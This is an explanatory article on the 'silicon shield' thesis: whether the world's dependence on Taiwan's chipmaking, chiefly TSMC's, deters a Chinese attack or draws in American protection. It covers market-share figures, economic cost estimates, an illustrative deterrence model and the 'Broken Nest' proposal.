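# Taiwan's Silicon Shield and the Leverage of Small States in the Chip Supply Chain

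## What the silicon shield is and how it is supposed to work

The silicon shield is the thesis that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chip industry helps deter a Chinese attack on the island. Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23.5 million people, about 130 kilometres from the Chinese coast at the nearest point. Beijing regards it as part of China and has never ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest maker of chips designed by other firms, is based on the island, and its factories produce most of the processors that train and run advanced AI. Craig Addison, a journalist who covered the Asian electronics industry, set out the thesis under that name in 2000. Taiwanese presidents, ministers and executives have since used, adapted and sometimes backed away from it.

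### How a leading-edge chip is made

Engineers first design a chip by laying out billions of transistors with specialised software, often using ready-made circuit blocks licensed from other companies. Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021), writing for Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, estimated that a new processor for a flagship smartphone could cost more than a billion dollars to develop. Firms such as Apple and Nvidia send their finished designs to a contract manufacturer, called a foundry, which makes the chips.

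The foundry prints the design onto silicon wafers in a factory called a fab. Machines coat the wafer with thin layers of insulating or conducting material and then with photoresist, a light-sensitive film. In lithography, ultraviolet light passes through a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and chemicals wash away the resist that the light has struck. Etching then removes material from the bare areas, and bombarding them with ions changes their electrical properties. The fab repeats this cycle hundreds of times to build up the layers, and adds the metal links between transistors in a similar way. The whole process takes 400 to 1,400 steps and, for advanced chips, 14 to 20 weeks. A fab for advanced logic chips, which compute rather than store data, costs roughly 20 billion dollars. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company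 ASML supplies. In the final stage, packaging, another plant slices the wafer into separate chips, encases them and tests them.

Different countries lead different stages of chip production. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024) reports that American firms took 68% of 2022 revenue in design software and licensed circuit blocks, 51% in chip design and 47% in manufacturing equipment. European and Japanese firms took most of the remaining equipment sales, and one European company had 87% of the lithography market. Mainland China and Taiwan together had nearly 60% of the world's packaging and testing capacity. Taiwan and South Korea fabricated almost all advanced logic chips.

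Taiwan dominates one stage of the chip supply chain and relies on other countries for much of the rest. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) lists some of what Taiwan's fabs must import, including ASML's machines and the minerals gallium and germanium, which come almost entirely from Chinese companies. The political scientist Roger Liu writes in *Beyond the Silicon Shield* that Taiwan controls few of the chain's chokepoints but operates its most strategically sensitive fabrication stage.

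### Where the "90%" comes from

Articles about Taiwan often credit it with making 90% of the world's most advanced chips. The number probably comes from a 2021 report by Varas and colleagues, which put 92% of manufacturing capacity "in nodes below 10 nanometers" in Taiwan and the other 8% in South Korea. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes were once named for the size of a transistor part, but the names are now mainly labels, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The report's data were for 2019, when nodes below 10 nanometres made up just 2% of world chip capacity.

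Later sources have repeated the figure without its date. Roger Liu gives a range of 90–92% and cites the US International Trade Commission, whose 2023 estimate is also 92%. The Stimson Center wrote in May 2026 that Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the kind AI needs, but gave no source.

Estimates that define what they count give Taiwan a lower share. The 2024 follow-up to the 2021 report, by Varadarajan and colleagues, put Taiwan at 69% of logic capacity below 10 nanometres in 2022, with South Korea at 31%. The drop from 92% may partly reflect growth in South Korea and partly differences in which production lines each report counted. *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024), by the research firm TrendForce, also counts 16- and 14-nanometre processes as advanced. It projected that Taiwan would have 66% of the world's advanced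 foundry capacity in 2024, ahead of South Korea at 11%, the United States at 10% and China at 9%.

Two thirds is therefore the best-documented figure for Taiwan's share of advanced chips, broadly defined, as of 2022 to 2024. A share near 90% is plausible for the newest generation, which AI companies want most, but the source usually cited for it describes the industry in 2019. The broad share is likely to fall. In March 2025, TrendForce (2025) forecast that Taiwan would have 58% of advanced capacity in 2030 and the United States 22%. By December, it had revised those forecasts to about 55% and 28%, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025).

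Another figure in circulation is TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market, which reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce data reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). It is one company's share of revenue from both old and new chips, including those TSMC makes abroad.

### Addison's argument

The thesis first appeared, in a less precise form, in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (Addison, 2000), a short comment piece for the International Herald Tribune. Addison started from the fact that Taiwan had become the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, after the United States and Japan. His case rested on computers and networking equipment as much as on chips. He named TSMC and two computer makers, Acer and Quanta, as examples of Taiwanese companies that China might damage. Their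 American customers included IBM, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Cisco. He argued that an attack on Taiwan would cut off much of the world's supply of this hardware and wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies in the United States, Japan and Europe.

Addison then considered how China and the United States would act. He wrote that China "will have to think long and hard" before any military action against Taiwan's economy, and he thought Jiang Zemin, China's president at the time, was well placed to understand why. Jiang had trained as an engineer and served as minister of electronics, and his son was a partner with a Taiwanese businessman in a chip fab project in Shanghai. American policy on whether to fight for Taiwan was deliberately vague, but Addison judged that America's dependence on the island's hardware made intervention "highly probable". He compared that hardware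 to Kuwait's oil in the Gulf War. As evidence he pointed to 1996, when China fired missiles into the Taiwan Strait before the island's first free presidential election and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups.

These are separate mechanisms, and the article develops the American one much further. Nearly all the damage it describes falls on American, Japanese and European firms, and it hardly explains how the loss would hurt China. That half of the thesis became explicit later, after Addison had expanded the argument in a 2001 book, *Silicon Shield: Taiwan's Protection Against Chinese Attack*, and a 2009 documentary. A Taipei Times reviewer summed up the film's claim as one of economic suicide, because the two economies had grown so entangled that China would ruin itself by attacking. The review also quotes Andy Grove of the chipmaker Intel, who called the situation "the computing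 equivalent of mutually assured destruction".

In the film, William Perry, the US defence secretary during the 1996 crisis, told Addison that the shield raises the stakes of an attack but is no absolute deterrent. Lee Teng-hui, Taiwan's president at the time, said that China had never intended to invade in 1996 and that Jiang was under pressure from his military to send a message. If Lee was right, the crisis is poor evidence for the shield, because there was no attack to deter. The reviewer added that no Chinese official appears in the film to explain Beijing's thinking.

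### The claim in later hands

The most prominent user of the phrase has been President Tsai Ing-wen, who published an essay in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* in October 2021 (Taiwan's Presidential Office, 2021). She called the semiconductor industry a "silicon shield" with which Taiwan could guard itself and other countries against "aggressive attempts by authoritarian regimes" to interrupt the world's supply chains. Elsewhere in the essay she wrote about Chinese military pressure, but she did not say that chips would hold it back. Within months a Taiwanese ministry was playing the term down, preferring to say that Taiwan has "an important position in the global supply chain" (Taipei Times, 2022).

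Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, came much closer to a claim about deterrence in July 2022. Asked on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2022) whether China's reliance on TSMC protected Taiwan or made it a more tempting target, Liu answered, "Nobody can control TSMC by force." He said an invasion would leave the fabs "non-operable" because they need constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software diagnosis. China made up about 10% of TSMC's business, he said, and losing TSMC's most advanced components would cause turmoil in China too, so "people will think twice on this". But he also said that chips would probably not be the most important worry in a war. A year later Liu told the New York Times that semiconductors would not be China's reason to invade, and added, "China will not not invade Taiwan because of semiconductors." The Taipei Times (2023),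 which quoted the remark, reasonably took it as a rejection of the silicon shield.

Taiwan's ministers have mostly spoken of economic importance. When reporters asked Wang Mei-hua, the economics minister, about Liu's CNN remarks, she replied that if something happened to Taiwan "the world would suffer the consequences", according to the Taipei Times. She did not address whether those consequences would deter an attack. In April 2025 Paul Liu, who headed the government's planning agency, described the chip and AI industries as shields for the country. He wanted to add silicon photonics, a technology that moves data with light, as another shield "to protect the local economy", in the wording of the Taipei Times (2025). By then, the term also covered industrial policy.

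"Indispensable" has since become the preferred term. Deputy Foreign Minister Francois Wu used it in December 2025, when he said that Taiwan would keep making the "most advanced" chips at home. AFP's *Taiwan to keep production of 'most advanced' chips at home* (2025) mentions the silicon shield alongside his remarks, but in the agency's own words. In January 2026 Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin told an audience in Washington that Taiwan would have an indispensable role in AI and in supply chains that exclude China, as Taiwan Today's *MOEA Minister Kung emphasizes Taiwan's global supply chain role* (2026) reported. In September President Lai Ching-te, Tsai's successor, instead presented Taiwan as a trusted partner that keeps its promises to supply the world, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan's chip prowess built on democracy, Lai says* (2026).

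The latest version, from November 2026, is aimed at Washington. Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States cannot win its technological contest with China alone and that Taiwan is its "indispensable" partner, according to Voice of America's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). This is the premise of Addison's American mechanism, updated from computers to AI. Addison concluded that the United States would therefore probably fight, but these ministers do not draw that conclusion themselves.

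### Both mechanisms in one inequality

A simple inequality shows how the two mechanisms fit together. It is only an illustration, since nobody can measure the quantities in it. Suppose that Beijing compares what it expects from an attack with what it expects from holding back. Deterrence works when

$$pV - M - C - qW < -R$$

The left side is the expected result of attacking. $V$ is the value that Beijing places on Taiwan, and $p$ is the chance of taking it. $M$ is the harm Beijing would suffer even if Taiwan made no chips, such as casualties, lost trade and sanctions. $C$ is the added harm from losing the chips. $W$ is the harm from fighting the United States, and $q$ is the chance that the United States intervenes. The right side is the result of not attacking. It is below zero because Beijing believes it also loses something by waiting, for instance if Taiwan drifts further from unification,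 and $R$ is that loss.

The term $C$ represents Addison's first mechanism, deterrence by punishment, which discourages an attack by making its consequences too severe, whether or not the attack succeeds. His second mechanism works through $q$.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $p = 0.7$, $V = 100$, $M = 30$, $q = 0.3$, $W = 60$ and $R = 10$, and that the harm to China from losing the chips is $C = 40$. The left side is then $70 - 30 - 40 - 18 = -18$, which is below $-10$, so China holds back. If China becomes less dependent on Taiwan and $C$ falls to 25, the left side rises to $-3$ and deterrence fails. Beijing still expects to lose by attacking, but it expects to lose more by holding back. If the chance of American intervention then rises to 0.5, the left side falls to $-15$ and deterrence returns.

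With the original $q$ of 0.3, the threshold for $C$ is 32. Below that, the chips do not deter an attack, however much their loss would hurt. If $M$ were 65 instead of 30, the chips would be superfluous, because China would hold back even with $C$ at zero. The shield decides the outcome only when everything else falls somewhat short of deterring an attack. This is one reason decades of peace in the Taiwan Strait cannot show that the shield works.

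The chips contribute more than $C$, because some of $q$ is also due to them. If $q_0$ is the probability that the United States would intervene for a Taiwan without chips, the shield adds $C + (q - q_0)W$. With $C = 40$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, that comes to $40 + 0.2 \times 60 = 52$. The two terms can change independently. $C$ would shrink if China's chip industry no longer needed TSMC, while new fabs in Arizona might shrink the second term and leave $C$ almost unchanged.

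The model leaves out a good deal. Most obviously, it treats $p$ as fixed, although American intervention would make a Chinese victory less likely. Suppose China's chance of success is 0.85 against Taiwan alone and 0.35 if the United States joins in. With $q$ at 0.3, the average is 0.7, as before. With $q$ at 0.5, it falls to 0.6, and the left side in the last example becomes $-25$ instead of $-15$, so the simple version understates the American mechanism.

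It also assumes that any attack would destroy the chip supply. If China could capture working fabs, they would add to $V$ and reduce $C$, so Mark Liu's insistence that nobody could run them by force matters to the argument. A blockade might interrupt the supply only temporarily. The terms can also overlap, since sanctions (part of $M$) might cut China off from advanced chips whatever happened to the fabs. Finally, the comparison is between attacking now and not attacking, which leaves out the option of attacking later. A government might have reason to wait if it expects $C$ to shrink in a few years, or to hurry if it expects $R$ to grow.

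Finally, every quantity in the inequality is Beijing's own estimate. Even an American president fully resolved to defend Taiwan won't deter Chinese leaders who put $q$ near zero, nor will a ruinous $C$ if nobody has told them about it. The Taipei Times reviewer went further and doubted that Chinese leaders would weigh costs this way at all on a question so tied to nationalism, particularly if they expected a quick victory.

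## Would the loss of Taiwan's chips deter China?

### Why the fabs would stop

An attack could stop Taiwan's fabs even if no missile hit them. In a February 2026 report republished by Insurance Journal (2026), economists at Bloomberg Economics expected China to launch cyberattacks or cut undersea cables, which could interrupt the fabs' utilities. They also thought engineers might be reluctant to work under siege. A blockade would keep supplies from arriving and finished chips from leaving. Many military targets are also close to industrial sites, so some direct damage might be unavoidable.

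Taiwan's electricity supply is a particular weakness. The island gets 48% of its power from natural gas and 38% from coal, mostly imported, and reportedly stores less than two weeks' worth of gas, according to *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a German Marshall Fund volume on what China would lose by attacking.

Even if China captured Taiwan's fabs intact, they would depend on foreign suppliers, as Mark Liu pointed out on CNN. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* names the American suppliers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, whose machines deposit thin layers on wafers or find nanometre-scale defects. Washington could forbid these companies to help the fabs, which could then no longer maintain their equipment.

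Customers would struggle to replace Taiwan's chips. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) explains that a company that changes its chip supplier has to alter its software design and repeat a lengthy certification. Chips are also harder to stockpile than oil.

### How much China would lose

Bloomberg's economists modelled a blockade and a war between China and the United States. They assumed each would last a year, although they thought both would probably end sooner.

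| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| World GDP, first year | −5.3% | −9.6% |
| China | −8.9% | −11% |
| United States | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| Taiwan | −12.5% | −40% (assumed) |
| US–China trade | 50% tariffs | none |
| Output lost in chip-using industries | 60% in advanced electronics, 30% elsewhere | 75% and 65% outside China; 30% chip shortfall in China |

The war would cost the world about 10.6 trillion dollars. To estimate the part due to chips, the economists started from Taiwan's share of 2024 capacity, which was 62% for cutting-edge logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. They then assumed that output in chip-using industries falls in proportion to the supply of chips, since one missing component can halt a production line. Stockpiles would reduce the loss. If every chip-dependent industry stopped completely, the war would cost more than 15% of world GDP.

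China's chip shortage in the war scenario is smaller than everyone else's because the economists assumed that China would stop exporting its own chips. That would cut other countries off from 32% of the world's capacity for older types of chips and leave more for Chinese factories.

The Institute for Economics and Peace, on Vision of Humanity, estimates that a full-scale conflict would cost the world 10 trillion dollars, close to Bloomberg's figure. It estimates the cost of a blockade at 2.7 trillion, less than half of what Bloomberg's percentage implies. By June 2026, a Bloomberg study estimated that a war would cost the world just over 8% of GDP, with the European Union more exposed than China, according to TechNews' *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元* (2026). All these estimates depend heavily on how long the crisis lasts and who joins in.

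### Separating the chips from the war

Deterrence depends on how much harm losing the chips adds to what China would suffer anyway ($C$ in the inequality above). In a blockade, this added harm is large. Bloomberg's economists attributed the damage mainly to missing chips and secondarily to tariffs. Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, from December 2022, supports this. It left out sanctions and military escalation and found well over 2 trillion dollars of activity at risk worldwide, including up to 1.6 trillion in the yearly revenue of companies that depend on Taiwanese chips. These are revenues, not GDP, and Rhodium assumed they would fall in proportion to the share of chips each industry buys from TSMC.

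In a war, losing Taiwan's chips would add less to China's losses, because a Chinese electronics factory that has already lost its American customers loses little more when it runs out of chips. The economists in Insurance Journal allowed for this overlap by counting only the larger of the two shocks to each industry. Removing the chip shortage from their war scenario would therefore reduce China's 11% loss by less than the shortage alone would cost.

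The other losses would be enormous. About $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade passes through the Taiwan Strait, including a third of China's imports in 2024, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) report covered in IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). Full G7 sanctions would cost the world economy $3 trillion, according to a 2023 study by the Atlantic Council and Rhodium that Mark Magnier reported on in the South China Morning Post. CSIS's *Scared Strait* argues that financial markets' reaction to a war would have a far larger effect than financial sanctions, at least at first.

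Eric Chan of the US Air Force concluded that the loss of the chip industry would be minor next to the rest of the damage from a war. Cliff (2022) agreed in the US Army War College podcast *Broken Nest*, noting that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone exceed $600 billion a year. Their conclusion is plausible for a war with the United States, but much less so for a blockade, where the loss of chips accounts for most of the damage.

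### Would Beijing accept the cost?

In the economic chapter of Greitens and colleagues, Logan Wright and Charlie Vest think China would start a major war only if it were so committed that economic losses had become secondary, and that even losses in the trillions would not necessarily stop it. They expect China's leaders to weigh the costs more carefully in a limited operation meant to send a political signal. The leaders have more reason to do so than they did five years ago, because domestic demand has weakened and growth now depends on exports.

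A limited operation might end before it caused a chip shortage. Businesses hold enough chips for several weeks, and Taiwan would probably run short of natural gas sooner. Wright and Vest suggest that China could impose a brief quarantine, extract a concession and then de-escalate. The threat of losing Taiwan's chips should therefore work best against a blockade long enough to exhaust those stocks, provided Beijing has not already decided to pursue it whatever the consequences.

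The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* accepts that the chips give China more to lose from using force but doubts that they amount to a shield. It argues that if Taiwan formally declared independence, China would almost certainly attack whatever the economic consequences. Restraint would then be worse for Beijing than any realistic loss of chips. Cliff added that unification would bring China few material benefits that it does not already get through trade and travel. Its value is mostly symbolic, so outsiders cannot calculate how much Beijing would give up for it.

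### Does China still have enough to lose?

American export controls have restricted China's access to the most advanced chips since October 2022. McKinney and Harris argued in *Deterrence Gap* (2024), a US Army War College monograph, that this has weakened the shield. They wrote that China could replace most of the simpler chips with its own and was already losing the advanced ones, so before long "nothing will be left to take away." They would have preferred Washington to keep China dependent for as long as possible.

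China still depends partly on Taiwan's chips. In 2024 it got about 36% of its imported chips from Taiwan, according to Domino Theory, although most of the experts it interviewed considered the idea that this dependence deters China outdated. Many Chinese companies also use TSMC's chips indirectly. TSMC makes most of the processors that the phone makers Xiaomi, Vivo, Oppo and Honor buy from Qualcomm and MediaTek, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal. Huawei is better protected because it has its own supply chain.

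Bloomberg's estimate of China's total loss in a war fell from 16.7% of GDP in early 2024 (the figure in USIP's *Costly Conflict*) to 11% in February 2026. The drop would fit China depending less on Taiwan's chips, but a change in the model could also explain it.

A halt in Taiwan's chip production might even benefit China relative to the United States. In the war scenario, advanced electronics production outside China would fall by 75%, while Chinese manufacturers would be short of only 30% of their chips. American share prices and investment depend heavily on optimism about AI, and Bloomberg's economists warned that a crash could make the American loss larger than they had estimated. If the Chinese government cared above all about overtaking the United States in AI, it might see idle fabs in Taiwan as an advantage, and therefore as a reason to attack.

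This argument holds only if Beijing puts its position in AI ahead of its economy as a whole. Bloomberg estimates that China would lose a larger share of its GDP than the United States in both scenarios, and nearly three times as large a share in a blockade.

### Would China invade to seize the fabs?

McKinney and Harris go further and argue that the shield has become a "Silicon Magnet". They reason that a country that can neither make nor buy the chips it needs may decide to take them.

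They quote two Chinese commentators in support. Chen Wenling, chief economist of a research group overseen by China's economic planning agency, was worried that TSMC was moving production to the United States. She said in a May 2022 speech that "we must seize TSMC" if the West imposed Russia-style sanctions, as the Taipei Times (2022) reported. According to McKinney and Harris, the Chinese government censored the remark. Chen Feng, an independent analyst, wrote that December that Taiwan's chip industry could be a "springboard" for China's economic transformation and that taking it would help shake American supremacy. These remarks are evidence that the idea of seizing Taiwan's chip industry circulates in China, but neither is a statement of policy.

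McKinney and Harris report that the Chinese government has rejected the idea that losing Taiwan's chips would deter it, saying that the semiconductor industry is not why it wants unification. They cite a December 2021 page from its Taiwan Affairs Office. The office has since mentioned TSMC mainly to criticise Washington and Taipei. In January 2025 its spokesman Chen Binhua said that some Americans saw the company as meat on a chopping block, to be destroyed if they could not have it, according to Global Times' *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'* (2025). A year later the office accused President Lai's government of being willing to destroy "the roots of Taiwan's industry" in its pursuit of foreign support, in a translation by Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan Affairs Office*. These statements reveal little about how Beijing would decide on war, because an office whose job is to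 promote unification would be unlikely to admit that TSMC was deterring China or that China wanted the fabs.

There is also disagreement over whether China could use the fabs. Chen Ming-tong, then Taiwan's intelligence chief, said in 2022 that even if China got hold of the "golden hen", it would lay no golden eggs. McKinney and Harris call it naive to assume that China could never use them. They note that about a tenth of Taiwan's expert chip workforce had already moved to China, that China could secure many of the rest with threats and bribes, and that other countries might be unwilling to cut off fabs they depended on.

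Captured machines and engineers could help China build its own chip industry in the long run, but that would take years, and advanced production would probably stop in the meantime. China also claimed Taiwan long before the island made chips. The fabs look more like a possible bonus of an invasion launched for other reasons than a motive for one.

### The "Broken Nest" proposal

Taiwan could try to reduce China's temptation to invade by threatening to destroy its own fabs. In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) built a strategy of deterrence by punishment around this threat. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest. They believed that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, so they wanted to make the island not worth conquering, without relying on an American threat of war.

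McKinney and Harris proposed "a targeted scorched-earth strategy" against TSMC's plants. Destroying them would cripple China's high-tech industries during a war, and the economic damage would last for years. China would have to be certain that Taiwan would carry out the threat, so they suggested a mechanism that would automatically destroy the plants once the authorities had confirmed an invasion. The United States and its allies would plan to evacuate Taiwan's chip engineers. Taiwan could also prepare to fire missiles at chip plants on the mainland.

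Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck its iron ore mines if Germany invaded, has been cited as a precedent. Germany never invaded, but Sweden sold it ore for most of the war, so Germany could get what it needed without invading. China can no longer freely buy the most advanced chips, so Sweden's example is weaker evidence that a similar threat by Taiwan would deter it.

McKinney and Harris added sanctions, guerrilla resistance and a signal that Japan, South Korea and Australia would be free to acquire nuclear weapons to the threat. They conceded that, on their own, "none of these expected punishments would suffice", but thought that together they might be enough.

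The other half of the strategy was to reduce what China would lose by holding back, a loss they believed was growing as Taiwan's people identified less with the mainland. Chinese public opinion may be increasing it too. *Deterrence Gap* cites a 2020–21 survey in which 55% of Chinese respondents supported armed unification, compared with 7% in a 2013 survey. They wanted Washington to state clearly that Taiwan's status was undetermined and that the United States had no plans to support independence, while still opposing any use of force. Beijing could then put off unification without fearing that it had lost Taiwan for good. As evidence that China can wait, they cited Mao Zedong's remark to Henry Kissinger in 1975 that Taiwan would return "in a hundred years."

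The main weakness of the plan to destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades is that China may not believe it would be carried out. Chen Ming-tong told legislators in 2022 that Taiwan had no plans to disable the plants, and the defence minister said in 2023 that Taiwan would not let the United States destroy them. An automatic trigger would prevent a last-minute change of mind, but a false alarm could destroy Taiwan's largest industry in peacetime.

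Even talking about destroying TSMC does harm. The Council on Foreign Relations article calls such talk a gift to Chinese propagandists and warns that it could weaken Taiwan's will to resist. In March 2023 China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, accused Washington of secretly preparing a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". When the American congressman Seth Moulton brought up the destruction of TSMC that year, media outlets, most of which supported Taiwan's opposition camp, used his words to portray the United States as an unreliable ally (Hioe, 2023). Moulton said that they had selectively clipped his remarks.

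The same article argues that threatening to blow up the fabs is unnecessary, because the United States could disable them by withholding equipment and services. If Chinese leaders already believe this, the threat adds little, except that the damage would be harder to reverse. It adds much more if they expect to get the fabs running again.

Cliff thought the proposal was worth taking seriously because anything that makes an attack more damaging to China helps deter one, but he objected to relying on it. He believed that China could not yet conquer Taiwan and that the United States should concentrate on keeping it that way. He also agreed with Chan that the reassurances McKinney and Harris recommended were already American policy.

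### What the absence of an invasion can prove

China has not invaded Taiwan since Addison published his thesis in 2000, but other factors could also explain the peace. The Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal attributes it to American military superiority, China's patience, Taiwan's caution about its status and growing ties across the strait.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the peace adds. Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that the shield works and that it does not, and puts the chance of peace since 2000 at 95% if it works and 90% if it does not. After observing peace, they should raise their confidence in the shield to

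$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.90} \approx 0.514$$

or from 50% to about 51%. An invasion would have been more informative, but even that would only have lowered their confidence to 33%.

A more useful test is whether China behaves differently when its dependence changes, and the export controls of October 2022 offer a rough version of it. If access to advanced chips had been restraining China, its pressure on Taiwan should have increased once it lost that access. Instead, Bloomberg's index of Chinese military activity and official rhetoric peaked around August 2022, before the controls, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. It rose again after Lai became president in 2024. Both increases fit political events better than changes in the chip trade. However, the index measures pressure short of war, and the shield could prevent an invasion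 without reducing that pressure.

Records of Chinese leaders' discussions would be the most direct evidence, especially if they showed that the expected loss of chips had led the leaders to reject or shorten a military operation. Their public remarks don't address this. In 2016 President Xi Jinping compared dependence on imported core technology to building a house "on top of someone else's walls", but he was worried about foreign suppliers in general. Shen Yi and Mo Fei of Fudan University in Shanghai predicted in 2022 that American pressure would eventually force China to develop a stronger chip industry, but that prediction isn't about whether to attack Taiwan either. China's purchases might be more revealing. If it built up large stocks of Taiwanese-made chips before a military crisis, that would suggest that its leaders expected the loss to hurt and were preparing to withstand it.

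## Would dependence on Taiwan's chips bring American protection?

Addison's second mechanism works only if the prospect of losing Taiwan's chips makes an American president more willing to fight, and if Chinese leaders expect this before they decide whether to attack. In the inequality, the chips must raise $q$, the chance of intervention, above $q_0$, the chance if Taiwan had no chips.

China's estimate of the chance that America would intervene may not have much room to rise. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, describe the fear of American intervention as a key reason for decades of Chinese restraint. McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, notes that China has spent 25 years developing weapons to keep American forces away from its coast, so its planners evidently think those forces might come. If $q_0$,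 the estimate without the chips, is already 0.8, the chips can add at most 0.2.

### Oil and cotton

Addison's model for an American rescue was Kuwait. Iraq invaded it in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out by the end of February 1991. Oil was an important reason, and Iraqi troops had reached the border of Saudi Arabia, which had even more of it. But Washington also wanted to show that one state could not annex another.

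Kuwait's oil did not deter Saddam Hussein, however. It was part of what he wanted, and he seems to have doubted that the Americans would accept the casualties of a major war. The world's dependence on Gulf oil was obvious, but he still misjudged what Washington would do. Taiwan would also be harder to rescue than Kuwait was, because the coalition could build up its forces for months in neighbouring Saudi Arabia and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

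The Confederacy tested a similar theory in the American Civil War. Southern states grew about three quarters of the cotton British mills used, and many Confederate leaders believed Britain would have to recognise their government, and perhaps break the Union's naval blockade, to keep the mills running. In 1861 Southerners held back cotton to hurry the decision. Britain stayed neutral. Its merchants had large stocks from earlier harvests. When these ran low, hundreds of thousands of people in Lancashire lost work, but India, Egypt and Brazil gradually sent more cotton. Intervention would also have meant siding with slaveholders and risking war with the Union, which sold Britain grain.

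Farmers can plant more cotton within a year. Replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion, according to a 2021 industry estimate that McCallion cites. Britain's patience during the cotton shortage is therefore a poor guide to how the United States would behave in a chip shortage. The cotton case is more useful as a reminder that a dependent country weighs the shortage against the consequences of going to war and looks for other suppliers, as the United States has already started to do before any war.

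### What Americans tell researchers

*Chips and democracy* (Lin, Fu and Chang-Liao, 2025) used two survey experiments to study when Americans would support military intervention abroad. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different descriptions of a situation, so that they can trace differences in the answers to differences in the descriptions. These experiments, run under different conditions in the world chip market, compared the effect of a country's form of government with the effect of its ability to make advanced chips.

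During a severe shortage, a country's production of advanced chips significantly increased support for intervention, but the effect diminished once supply stabilised. Democracy had a more consistent effect. Support also rose when the country built advanced chip plants in the United States, which Lin and colleagues attribute to both strategic interest and a sense of fairness between partners.

An attack on Taiwan would itself cause a severe chip shortage, which limits how much the fading effect weakens the silicon shield. If Americans reacted as they did in the earlier shortage, they would care most about chips just when their president had to decide whether to defend Taiwan. But Beijing has to predict the American response before deciding whether to attack, when chips are plentiful and Americans may show little interest in fighting for them.

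Moral reasons also affect whether Americans support an intervention. In an experiment described in *A matter of principle*, they were considerably more willing to support one when the local population consented, even if the mission was cheap and likely to succeed anyway. Taiwan would presumably benefit from this effect with or without TSMC.

Chips seem to matter more in a 2025 poll by the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation and Institute. According to the Taipei Times, 75% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans supported sending troops to defend Taiwan. When the pollsters supplied reasons, support rose to 81% and 80%. The most popular reason, at 71%, was that Taiwan is one of the world's largest chipmakers. Two other reasons got 70% each. One was that defending Taiwan is critical to the defence of allies such as Japan, and the other was that failing to do so would show China that the United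 States does not stand up for its friends.

The poll is weaker evidence about chips than the experiments are. Respondents heard several reasons, so nobody can tell how much of the increase was due to any one of them. Hearing a list of arguments for something also tends to raise support for it, whatever the arguments are. People who already want to defend Taiwan can agree that chips are a good reason without having been persuaded by it. Chips' one-point lead over the other reasons is meaningless. The poll does show that support was high before anyone mentioned chips.

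These surveys are evidence about how much political resistance a president might meet, which is only one influence on $q$. None of them put respondents in the position of a president who has just learned that China has sunk an American ship.

### The case against fighting for chips

McCallion is a fellow at Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy. His main objection is that a war would cost the United States far more than the chips are worth. He cites a RAND study which estimated that a year of severe war would reduce American GDP by 5–10% and China's by 25–35%. He argues that if losing the chips would be too expensive to bear, a war would be too.

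A supporter of the shield could reply that the purpose of threatening war is to avoid having one. That is a fair reply, but it requires the threat to work very well. Bloomberg's economists estimated that the United States would lose 3.2% of GDP in the first year of a blockade and 6.6% in a war. Suppose that, without an American commitment to fight, China blockades Taiwan with probability $p_0$ and the United States stays out. With a commitment, China attacks with probability $p_1$ and the result is war. The commitment then reduces the expected American loss only if

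$$6.6\,p_1 < 3.2\,p_0, \quad \text{or} \quad p_1 < 0.48\,p_0$$

If the chance of an attack without the commitment is 10%, the commitment has to bring it below 4.8%. This calculation leaves out deaths and the risk of nuclear escalation, which count against fighting. It also leaves out whatever Americans value in Taiwan besides its economy, and the possibility that China would permanently control the island's chip exports if nobody stopped it.

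McCallion doubts that a stronger commitment would lower the risk. Building up American forces takes years, and Beijing may attack before the build-up is complete if it sees its prospects getting worse. He would rather the United States reassure China and use the time to develop other sources of chips. Brookings' *A strategy for staying out* adds that Congress is unlikely to pay for a much larger military and that China could match any increase, which might set off an arms race.

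Once an attack has started, chips become an even weaker reason to fight, because the fabs would probably have stopped and a war would not restart them. But American dependence should make the most difference in the first weeks of a blockade, when the fabs are still intact and escorted ships might keep them supplied.

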